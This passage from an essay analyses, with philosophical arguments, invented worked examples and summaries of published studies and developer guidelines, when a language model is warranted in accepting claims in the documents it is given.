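The last fraction measures how strongly the habit supports T. Suppose gold-context training produces an accepting model 95% of the time, whatever the later documents are like. The fraction is then 1, so someone who thought T was 50% likely should still think so after learning of the habit.

Suppose the developer trains the model on a random sample of the documents it will later be given, and checks the target answers against the facts. This training might produce an accepting model 90% of the time if most of the documents are true, and 20% of the time if they are not. The fraction is then 4.5, and the probability of T rises from 50% to about 82%. The habit is then evidence for T, although it also came from training.

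The debunking argument therefore shows that a model's trust in documents is not a sign that they deserve it. But in the gold-context case the probability stayed at 50%. The man on the beach can still look up the medical evidence about swimming, and accepting documents may likewise be warranted for reasons unrelated to how the model acquired the habit.

### A sound rule with a poor history

A girl learns her multiplication tables from a printed card, and her father gives her a sweet whenever her answer matches the card. She learns that 7 × 8 is 56, which is correct, even though she would have learned 54 if that had been printed on the card.

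Burge could defend acceptance in the same way. He derives his principle from the nature of reason, and no step of the derivation depends on how the hearer came to be trusting. If the derivation works, hearers are entitled to accept intelligible claims by default, whether their trust comes from instinct, upbringing or training. This doesn't answer Graham's objections to the derivation, but those concern lying and honest error rather than the origin of the hearer's trust.

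This is a better defence of the rule than of the model. Burge's principle allows an exception when there are stronger reasons not to believe a source, but gold-context data contains no such cases. A model that learned only from this data would follow the principle only when nothing counted against the document. Models do acquire some caution elsewhere, since they often reject absurd claims. But the small models that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards a suggested answer even when told that its source was never right, which no version of Burge's principle permits.

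The hearer's history also matters within Burge's theory, because an entitlement requires an ability that is reliable in normal conditions. On Graham's reading, normal conditions are those in which the ability arose, which for a model would presumably include its training. So even if the acceptance principle is correct regardless of history, a particular model's entitlement under it may depend on its training data.

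### What is the habit for?

Some philosophers hold that a belief's warrant depends on whether the process that produced it is working as it is supposed to. This view is called *proper functionalism*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes Alvin Plantinga's version as the most prominent. Graham has developed another, in which a process gets its function from its history.

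A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. In *Warrant, functions, history*, Graham counts an effect as a function of an item if it benefits the larger system and the item exists or persists because of that benefit. He considers a belief warranted when it comes from a normally working process, one of whose functions is to form true beliefs reliably.

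On Graham's account, a structure can acquire a function through a short history of feedback. A four-year-old learning to tie his shoes fumbles at first and keeps the movements that work. Tying shoes then becomes the function of whatever brain structure underlies the skill. The account allows any feedback mechanism that responds to benefits, so it does not exclude a model's training merely because evolution played no part.

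However, the habit may not have a function if a function must benefit the system that has it. Graham discusses clay crystals that build dams in streams, which leads to more crystals of the same kind. The crystals exist because of what they do, but building dams is not their function, because nothing is good or bad for a crystal. Perhaps nothing is good or bad for a language model either. Someone could reply that the model is part of a larger system that includes its users, who do benefit from good answers. Graham's earlier work also did not require a function to provide a benefit.

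Suppose that a model's habits can have functions. Acceptance may then have been selected for truth or for agreement with the label. In gold-context data the two always occur together, as a heart's pumping and thumping do. One way to separate them is to consider what would happen if only one were present. A heart that pumped silently would still keep its owner alive, but one that thumped without pumping would not. Similarly, a false answer that matched the label would have lowered the loss, and a true answer that did not match would have raised it. By this test, the habit's function is to produce agreement with the label, and truth is a side effect.

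But one function can serve another. The tongue moves food around the mouth, which helps nourish the body and so keep the animal alive. Graham counts all three as functions of the tongue in *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*. Agreement with the label could likewise serve the function of producing true answers, if developers keep training models this way because the answers are often true.

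Graham gives an argument of this form about human speech, based on Coady's thought experiment about Martians whose reports about absent things are always false. The Martians would learn not to rely on one another's reports, and Graham adds that speakers would then have no reason to keep making them. He concludes that people keep making assertions partly because assertions give hearers true beliefs often enough to be worth listening to. Similarly, if the answers models took from documents were never true, most users would stop asking for them.

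Which description is right depends on why developers chose such data and kept using it. A company that wants correct answers about medicine is selecting for truth, while one that wants faithful summaries is selecting for agreement with the text. Because both could use the same dataset, we cannot tell from the training examples alone which description is right.

Even if the habit's function is to produce true beliefs, Graham's account requires that its function be to produce them reliably, and a habit that is right often enough to be useful may still be far from reliable. He therefore claims an entitlement only for comprehension combined with *filtering*, which is sensitivity to signs that a claim is false or its source untrustworthy. He is willing to grant that comprehension without filtering may not have reliability as a function. In his view, filtering catches some falsehoods and discourages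 speakers from lying, since they might be exposed. Gold-context exercises train comprehension but contain nothing to filter out, so on this account they are a poor basis for an entitlement.

### Beyond the training conditions

If training selected for acceptance using exercises like those in SQuAD, where the passages were mostly true, one might conclude that acceptance is warranted at most in similar conditions, and so not for an invoice from a stranger.

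Plantinga's theory supports roughly this conclusion. On his view, a belief has warrant only if the believer's faculties are working properly, in the kind of environment they were designed for, and according to a design plan successfully aimed at truth. As Graham notes, Plantinga rejects accounts that base functions on history, so on his theory warrant depends on the design plan, not on the selection that led to it.

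On Plantinga's theory, a belief is warranted only if the design behind it is aimed at truth. The theory seems easy to apply to language models because they have actual designers, but a design can have other aims. A seriously ill person may expect to recover because hope helps people survive, and that expectation could be part of a good design without being warranted. A developer who uses reading exercises to make a model faithful to its text is aiming at accurate reporting. If the model then accepts what it reads, it does something the design was not meant to produce.

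Graham's theory is more lenient about unfamiliar conditions. If a surgeon removes a heart and keeps it beating in a dish, the heart is working normally, although it pumps no blood. Graham thinks warrant can similarly persist when a person leaves normal conditions without noticing. Even a brain in a vat that a deceiver feeds false experiences could have warranted beliefs. A model with a suitable history could then be warranted in accepting forged invoices, even if the company lost money by paying them.

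Such a warrant might matter little to a developer. Graham considers Swampman, an exact physical copy of Barack Obama that lightning accidentally produces from a log in a swamp. He holds that Swampman's heart has no function at first, but acquires one once its pumping has helped keep Swampman alive. Similarly, two models could have exactly the same weights even though one developer checked the training answers against the world and the other checked them only against the passages. The models would respond to every document in the same way, so there would be no practical reason to prefer either, but on a history-based view one might be entitled to its beliefs and the other not.

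### Children also begin by trusting

Children don't choose how they come to trust people either, and few people conclude that children should believe nobody. Fricker requires adults to have positive reasons for believing what they are told, but makes an exception for children who are still developing. Perhaps she should extend that exception to language models.

Fricker thinks that children probably go through a stage of *simple trust*, in which they believe whatever a speaker seriously asserts and cannot yet conceive that it might be false. A child at this stage could not defend her belief by saying "Someone told me so", because she does not fully understand what telling involves. Fricker thinks this trust is essential to how an infant acquires a language and a picture of the world. A child who waited for evidence that her parents were reliable before believing them would never learn the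 words she needed to describe that evidence.

Pretraining somewhat resembles this stage, since a model also acquires its language from text that it cannot yet assess. Reading exercises usually come later, when the model, like the adult Sam with the alien diary, has already learned many ways testimony can go wrong. It is then hard to excuse the model as a simple truster, even if it fails to use what it has learned.

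Children also start to filter what they are told very early. Graham cites experiments in which a speaker pointed to a familiar object and gave it the wrong name, such as calling a cup a dog. Sixteen-month-olds paid more attention to this speaker than to one who named things correctly, and 18-month-olds sometimes corrected the mistake. By three or four, children were less likely to believe a hesitant speaker and more likely to believe one who had been right before. *Entitled to trust philosophical frameworks and evidence from children* similarly reports that young children tend to trust what they hear but are sensitive to inaccurate messages and to characteristics of the speaker.

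These findings do not clearly favour the acceptance principle over the positive-reasons requirement. Lackey argues, in a paper summarised by the Diversity Reading List, that if the objection from small children works against the requirement, a variant of it works equally well against default acceptance. A child who is too young to weigh reasons for trust may also be too young to recognise a defeater. Iizuka (2024) discusses the same difficulty in *Implications for the Testimonial Reductionism/Anti-Reductionism Debate from Psychological Studies of Selective Trust*. A model that overlooks defeaters would, like such a child, be unable to follow either rule properly.

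The comparison with children fails most clearly after the trusting stage. Suppose a girl's brother tells her that the sweet shop is open, and she walks there and finds it closed. She has suffered for believing him and can remember who misinformed her. If a model reads the wrong opening hours on a website and passes them on, the user makes the wasted trip. The model normally learns nothing from this unless the user complains, and even then it retains the correction only while the complaint remains in its input. To change the model's weights, a developer has to include such cases in further training.

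Reynolds makes a related distinction between constraints that come from corrections made before a model's training ended and live routes by which the model can find and fix new errors. Running a program is a live route, because a failed test can expose a mistake while the model is still working. This feedback can help the model correct a particular answer, but it does not by itself make the model more careful with the next document.

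So a model can lose its early trust in documents only if someone trains it to. Hong and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a component to recognise falsified documents. But training on gold-context data prolongs the trust, because the model is rewarded for believing every passage. A child would be in a similar position if everyone she met until adulthood told her only the truth, and she then moved to a city where many people tried to deceive her.

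### Doubt would come from training too

Suppose that a developer wants a more sceptical model, so it falsifies half of the training passages and always makes the truth the target. If the model cannot tell the false passages from the true ones, it will learn to doubt them all. A defender of trust could then use the debunking argument against this doubt, almost word for word. The model doubts documents because its training rewarded doubt, and it would doubt them just as much if every document it later received were accurate.

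The calculation gives the same result for a model trained to doubt. If this training produces a doubting model 95% of the time, whatever the later documents are like, the doubt is no evidence that those documents are unreliable. A model that has had no reading exercises is not a neutral starting point either, because it still has habits from pretraining. Even a model that suspends judgement has to learn when to do so.

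The knowledge that a model uses to resist a document also comes from training. A model rejects the claim that the United States fought Taiwan in World War I because "Germany" appeared in that context many times in its training text, and it would have learned "Taiwan" if that had appeared instead. Someone who dismissed every product of training would have to dismiss this knowledge too, and the model would then have no grounds for correcting the passage.

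A habit's origin in training does not by itself favour the acceptance principle or the positive-reasons requirement. It matters more whether the training would have produced a different habit if real documents had been more or less reliable. Gold-context data, in which the supplied passage always contains the right answer, would produce the same habit either way, as would passages that a developer falsifies at an arbitrary rate. A representative sample of documents with independently checked answers would produce a habit that depends on how reliable the documents are, whether the resulting model turned out trusting or suspicious.

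## Which rule gives better results for which documents?

Suppose a developer is building a model that answers questions, each accompanied by one document. The model can accept the document and give the document's answer, or reject it and answer from stored knowledge. The developer wants as many correct answers as possible and is considering three rules. Under a *plain default*, the model accepts every document. Under the second rule, it accepts a document only if it has positive reasons to. Under a *monitored default*, it accepts a document unless something seems wrong.

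### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Let *r* be the share of documents that are true, and *m* the accuracy of the model's stored knowledge, which is 0.6 whether the document is true or false. Under a given rule, the model accepts a share *h* of the true documents and a share *f* of the false ones. Accepting a true document always gives a correct answer, and accepting a false one never does. When the model rejects a document, it is right with probability *m*. This gives

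accuracy = rh + m[r(1 − h) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

| Rule | h | f | Accuracy | At r = 0.95 | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain default | 1 | 1 | r | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Positive reasons first | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.23r + 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.685 |
| Monitored default | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.752r + 0.24 | 0.954 | 0.616 |

Suppose 500 of 1,000 documents are true. A model that needs positive reasons accepts 250 of the true documents and 25 of the false ones. It answers the other 725 questions from stored knowledge and gets 435 of them right, for a total of 685 correct answers. A model with a monitored default accepts 490 true documents and 300 false ones, and gets 126 of the remaining 210 questions right, for a total of 616.

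If 950 of the documents are true, a model that requires positive reasons to believe a document rejects 475 of the true ones because it knows too little about their sources. When it answers from its stored knowledge instead, it gets 190 of those 475 questions wrong.

The positive-reasons-first rule does better than the plain default when fewer than about 74% of the documents are true, and better than the monitored default when fewer than about 63% are true. The plain default does better than the monitored default only when more than about 97% are true, because there are then too few false documents for catching some of them to make up for the true ones the monitor rejects.

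A model that ignored every document would score 0.6. So when half the documents are true, the monitored default does hardly better than ignoring them, and the plain default does worse.

The figures for the "positive reasons first" rule assume that the model is good at recognising reliable sources, but the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested could barely tell reliable news sites from unreliable ones. If a model accepted half the true documents and half the false ones, its accuracy would be 0.5r + 0.3. When half the documents are true, that is 0.55, which is lower than if the model ignored them all.

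The example also probably understates the monitored default's score. A model often notices that a document is false because it already knows the right answer, so its stored knowledge should be more accurate than usual when it rejects a false document. If it answered correctly every time it did so, the monitored default would score 0.696 instead of 0.616 when half the documents are true, slightly higher than the "positive reasons first" rule.

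### When the model knows little

Rejecting a document helps only if the model has a better answer, and it usually has none for events after its training ended. If *m* falls to 0.1, positive reasons first beats the monitored default only when fewer than about 11% of the documents are true. Monitoring would probably also catch fewer false documents, because the model would have less to compare them with. But even if monitoring caught none and the model accepted everything, positive reasons first would do better only when fewer than about 17% of the documents were true.

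If *m* rises to 0.9, as it might for well-known history, positive reasons first gives better results than the monitored default whenever fewer than about 91% of the documents are true. The 91% figure probably overstates its advantage, since a model with that much background knowledge would also detect more of the false documents.

When the model has no stored knowledge, the plain default gives the most correct answers no matter how few documents are true, because a rejected document never leads to a correct answer. This is a poor reason to believe everything, though, because counting only correct answers treats a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know".

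### When mistakes are costly

Suppose that the model has no stored knowledge and declines to answer when it rejects a document. A correct answer earns one point, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. The average score is then

score = rh − c(1 − r)f

If a mistake loses one point (*c* = 1), positive reasons first scores higher than the monitored default when fewer than about 53% of the documents are true. If *c* is 10, the threshold rises to 92%. For example, when 90% of the documents are true and *c* is 10, positive reasons first scores 0.40, the monitored default 0.28 and the plain default −0.10.

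If a right answer earns one point, a mistake loses c points, and not answering scores zero, then answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when a mistake loses one point and about 91% when it loses ten.

Default acceptance suits subjects on which the model has little stored knowledge, unless a mistake would be serious enough to favour requiring reasons first. For a stock database that an engineer has checked against the shelves, almost any form of default acceptance will work. A monitored default suits a news report about yesterday's factory closure, since the model has no other information about it and a mistake would usually do little harm. The model should require reasons before accepting an anonymous page about World War I, because its stored knowledge of the subject is probably better than the author's. It should also require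 reasons before accepting an invoice with a new account number, even though it has no stored knowledge of the account, because paying the wrong person is expensive.

### Why no fixed rule wins everywhere

Each accuracy formula in the table is a straight line in *r*, and each line is highest over some range. Pham Van and Tran (2026) prove a general version of this in *Don't Pick a Winner*, assuming that deployments differ only in how often the documents are right. As that share changes, the score of any rule that ignores it moves in a straight line between the rule's score on wrong documents and its score on right ones. A system that knew the share could use the best rule for each deployment, so it would match any fixed rule where that rule was best and beat it elsewhere.

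To test this, they built a set of questions called GRACE, in which each question comes with a list of facts from Wikidata, a public database. They changed only the facts, which could be correct, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. They scored each system by the percentage of answers it got right minus the percentage it got wrong.

None of the thirteen methods that Pham Van and Tran compared did well both when the supplied facts were right and when they were wrong. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that started from the model's stored knowledge avoided such low scores when the facts were wrong, but scored only 40 and 1 when they were right.

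A method called AdaCAD measures how strongly a document disagrees with a model's stored knowledge, and gives the document more influence as the disagreement grows. In a Llama 3.1 model, the disagreement was greater on average when the document's facts were wrong. But among the wrong facts, it was almost the same whether the model's stored answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367), so it could not show whether to trust the document or the stored answer.

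In 267 cases, the model could answer correctly on its own but the supplied facts were wrong. Given those facts, it answered wrongly in 19.9% of the cases without AdaCAD and in 69.7% with it. A monitored default that relied on conflict alone would have a similar weakness, so it also needs evidence about which side is mistaken, such as the model's confidence in its own answer.

### Giving both answers

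A model can avoid some of these choices by reporting both answers and letting the user decide, as in "The page gives Leeds as his birthplace, but I remember York." This also helps when the model cannot tell whether the user wants the passage's content or the model's stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues point out that the same passage can help or harm depending on which of these the task calls for.

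In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023) trained a single model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from its own knowledge. They took questions from Natural Questions, along with the passages that answered them, and altered some of the passages using the method of Longpre and colleagues. One passage listed Ukraine's neighbours, and the altered version replaced "Ukraine" with "Brazil". When asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the model had to give "Brazil" as the passage's answer and "Ukraine" as its own. If the passage was blank or about something else, the passage's answer should be "unanswerable" and the model's own should still be "Ukraine".

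In this training, the model has to give both the passage's answer and the true answer, and the two sometimes differ. This separates the two tasks, which training on gold-context data does not do.

The largest model, a T5 with 11 billion weights, correctly gave the passage's answer for 84.9% of the altered passages, compared with 66.8% for a model trained only on ordinary passages and single answers. Its two answers were identical for 18.5% of the altered passages. This rose to 92.5% when Neeman and colleagues left the blank and unrelated passages out of the training data, so the altered passages alone had not taught the model to give two different answers.

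The model did much worse on its own answers, which were right 31.1% of the time with a blank passage, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with a true one. The three figures would have been about the same if these answers had come from stored knowledge alone. Sometimes the model gave the passage's error as both answers, as it did with a passage that named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis.

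This makes agreement between the two answers misleading. With true passages, the answers matched 93.6% of the time, which a user could easily take as confirmation from a second source. But the model could answer fewer than a third of the questions with a blank passage, so it must have used the passage for both answers in most cases. A developer could separate the answers more strictly by getting one of them from a different model that never sees the document. Lee and colleagues' comparison of models tuned with and without passages also supports this option.

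### What followed

Neeman and colleagues' model did not indicate which of its answers to believe, and later work has tried to add this step. According to Pham Van and Tran, Wang and co-authors argued in 2024 that models should give one answer per source, but found that models rarely do. In 2025, Huang and co-authors made a model's reliance on a document depend on the model's confidence in its own answers.

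*When to Trust Context* (2025) turns this idea into a procedure. The model first answers without the document, and the system records the model's confidence. The model then judges whether the document is reasonable. If so, it gives the document's answer. If not, it gives its own answer when its confidence is high and declines to answer when its confidence is low. This procedure is a monitored default if a document counts as reasonable whenever nothing seems wrong with it. If the model must first find evidence in the document's favour, the procedure requires positive reasons.

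Pham Van and Tran's own system has the model write short notes on what it learned in training about the supplied facts before it answers. The model writes these notes six times, because its output tends to stay the same when it has learned a fact and to vary when it is guessing. A small trained component estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then states what each source supports, and a final step picks an answer or declines to give one, taking into account how often documents in that setting are right.

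The notes helped a lot when the model knew the answer and the supplied facts were wrong. In these cases, they raised the Qwen model's share of right answers from 8.2% to 67.0%, and the Llama model's from 12.0% to 32.2%. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, having answered the question earlier helped much less, perhaps because nothing made the models compare their answers with the false sentence.

When given the true share of correct documents, the system outscored the best existing method at every mixture of correct and incorrect ones, by up to 26 points. A real developer would have to estimate that share, for example by checking a sample of documents. The advantage disappeared on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, because weighing a document against the model's own knowledge can't help much when the model has none.

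### Hedging and acting

Reporting also has a drawback. A user who asks for the boiling point of water wants a direct answer, not an account of what one website says. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI ranks the five responses without scoring them, so the scores here are invented for illustration. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.3 and a confident wrong answer −1. If *q* is the probability that the document is right, a confident answer scores 2*q* − 1 on average and a hedged one *q* − 0.3. The model would then do best to state the document's claim in its own voice when *q* is above 70%, attribute it to the document when *q* is between 30% and 70%, and leave it out when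 *q* is below 30%. The option of attributing the claim makes the choice of rule matter less, but the model still has to estimate how likely the document is to be right.

In some tasks, the model can't hedge. If a developer asks for "just the translation" because another program will use the output, OpenAI wants the model to supply it without comment. In a conversation, the model may also point out a problem in the text. But a user who asked because they didn't know the answer may be unable to choose between two.

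Reporting is least useful when the model has to act. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that browse the web and carry out tasks for users with little input from them. If such a system is only partly confident in the account number on an invoice, it still has to pay, refuse or find out more.

Finding out more is often the best choice. Suppose a payment to the wrong account loses £1,000, and a telephone call to the supplier costs £10 in staff time and always reveals a false account number. The call is worth making if more than 1% of such invoices are false. An invoice that is 98% likely to be genuine is therefore worth checking before payment, even though it is reliable enough to summarise. The models that Luo and colleagues tested were not consistently more careful when the stakes were higher.

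### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI are less explicit about whether their models should believe a document's claims than about whether they should obey its instructions.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about all "conversational inputs", including documents, search results, tool outputs and reports from other copies of Claude that it has given work to. The constitution's advice on established programming tools resembles the acceptance principle, and the requirement to keep using judgement adds the monitoring.

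For claims of fact, the constitution comes closest to a monitored default. Even Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of low-quality websites, which may look like a demand for positive reasons, also fits that default, because a site's poor quality is itself a reason for doubt. Messages presented as coming from Anthropic are an exception. Claude should assume by default that they do not come from Anthropic, and be suspicious of any such claim that it cannot verify. Claude therefore needs positive reasons to believe this claim, which an impostor would have an obvious motive to make.

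The Model Spec deals with truth separately from instructions. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks its models to rely on evidence from reliable sources and to make sure their factual claims are correct. A model that is not confident enough should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer.

This means a claim needs support before the model accepts it, so for statements in the model's own voice the Model Spec comes closest to positive reasons first. It is a lenient version because the reasons can come from other texts. In one example, the approved answer to a question about Paraguay's population comes from a web search and names both the website and the United Nations data behind it. An answer from an older census counts as a violation because it is probably out of date. In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. Nobody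 has confirmed the claim in the approved answer, so the model reports it without endorsing it, beginning with "There are reports suggesting".

OpenAI's guidance on actions also leans towards requiring positive reasons for trust. Before using a tool, a model should consider whether the tool and whoever it connects to are trustworthy. It should prefer reversible steps and ask for confirmation when a mistake would be serious.

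According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the text clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for documents because users often rely on a document's claims in their requests, for example when they ask for a leaflet based on a mistaken article.

Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with the Model Spec as a whole and reported 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

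OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would probably differ most over an unfamiliar website that shows no sign of being reliable or unreliable. If such a site gives Leeds as the birthplace of an obscure botanist, a model following OpenAI's text should look for a second source or hedge. Anthropic's examples cover a tool with a good reputation and a website with a bad one, so Claude would have to use its judgement about a site with no reputation.
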